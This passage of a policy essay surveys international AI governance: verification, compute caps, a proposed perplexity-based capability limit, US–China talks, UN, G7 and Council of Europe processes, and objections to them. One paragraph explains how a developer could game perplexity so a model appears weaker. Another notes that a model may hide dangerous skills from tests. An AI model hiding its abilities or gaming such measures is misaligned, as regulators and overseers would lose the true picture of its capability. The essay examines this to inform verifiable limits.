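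Inspections also last only as long as governments allow them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that in 2023 Russia stopped allowing inspections under the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

### What a common limit could measure

A limit shared by rivals has to be based on something that matters and that each side can check. Training compute is fairly easy to check, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) used it in an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI. But a fixed cap on compute would allow more dangerous models as training methods improved.

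On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

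To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a real text and records the probability that it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, before seeing it:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. The measure is exact and easy to compute, and it would identify a model that had become better at predicting text with less computing power.

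Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

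A developer could game the score with a simple change to the model's output. A model that gives the correct word a probability of 90% every time has a perplexity of about 1.1. If its developer added a final step that halved this probability and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other words, the perplexity would double to about 2.2 and the model would look much weaker, but its first choice would still be correct. Inspectors could catch this by examining the model's internals, but rivals are unlikely to give each other that access.

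Perplexity also gives no obvious point at which a model exceeds human ability, because language models surpassed people at predicting the next word years ago. Tests of dangerous skills are closer to what governments worry about, though a model may hide those skills. Combining measures seems more promising than relying on any one of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty in which a compute threshold triggers audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. The threshold would only have to identify which projects need an audit, and rivals can check compute use more easily than a model's abilities.

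### Where diplomacy stands

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The published wording on the channel doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, American officials could use the channel to warn Beijing but would have no clear duty to do so.

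Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the talks on November 19, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

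Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this. Even if both governments keep the promise, it does not require anyone to test a public chatbot. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United Nations has created two bodies with wider membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American opposition. They summarise the evidence each year but do not tell governments what policies to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others.

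The G7's reporting framework, which the OECD runs, asks AI developers to describe how they manage risks. The answers are public and easy to compare, but companies take part voluntarily and nobody audits what they write.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced a binding convention on AI in 2024. Countries that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI. They must also address the risks from private companies, but can decide how. Countries do not have to apply the convention to national security, and it does not require audits or licences for language models.

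| Process | What it requires | Penalty for not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | Political promises to talk and to set up a way to report incidents | None announced |
| UN scientific panel | A yearly report from the experts; nothing from governments or companies | None |
| UN global dialogue | Nothing beyond discussion | None |
| G7 reporting framework | Answers from companies that choose to take part | None |
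| Council of Europe convention | Legal measures and regular reports from countries that ratify | Discussion among members, no fines |

None of these processes can stop a company from training or releasing a model. They could still prepare for stronger rules by giving governments shared evidence and practice in reporting. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that arms control for AI will fail without ways to check that countries keep their commitments, and none of the five has inspectors.

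### Objections

Governments dislike letting outsiders judge their laws, and Trump has rejected global regulation of AI. The proposal by Trager and colleagues leaves licences and punishments to each country, so it would be easier to accept than an agency with powers over companies. But a country that depends on foreign chips or customers would find it hard to refuse.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Trager and colleagues write that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. That treaty still has no inspectors. Belfield would limit visits to the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips for tampering, without looking at what they compute. This would protect secrets, but inspectors would learn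 nothing about how the models behave.

Poorer countries could end up following rules they had no part in writing. Belfield acknowledges that people already criticise the Non-Proliferation Treaty for dividing countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Rich countries can also escape penalties. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest mark for keeping track of who really owns companies, but FATF never put it on its grey list. Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier developers seats on the board of their proposed organisation and share safe AI technology with them. Powerful countries may want more votes in return for joining, so the organisation would have to give up some fairness to include them.

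International bodies can also be slow. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* warns that AI companies can change global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules. The IAEA took about 13 years to agree on its model for inspections. The FATF, however, published its 40 recommendations less than a year after the G7 created it, because it began with a small group and did not wait for a treaty. A few governments could start this way with common rules for reporting incidents and counting chips, then admit other governments that met those rules. They could move quickly without China, but would have no way to inspect Chinese developers.
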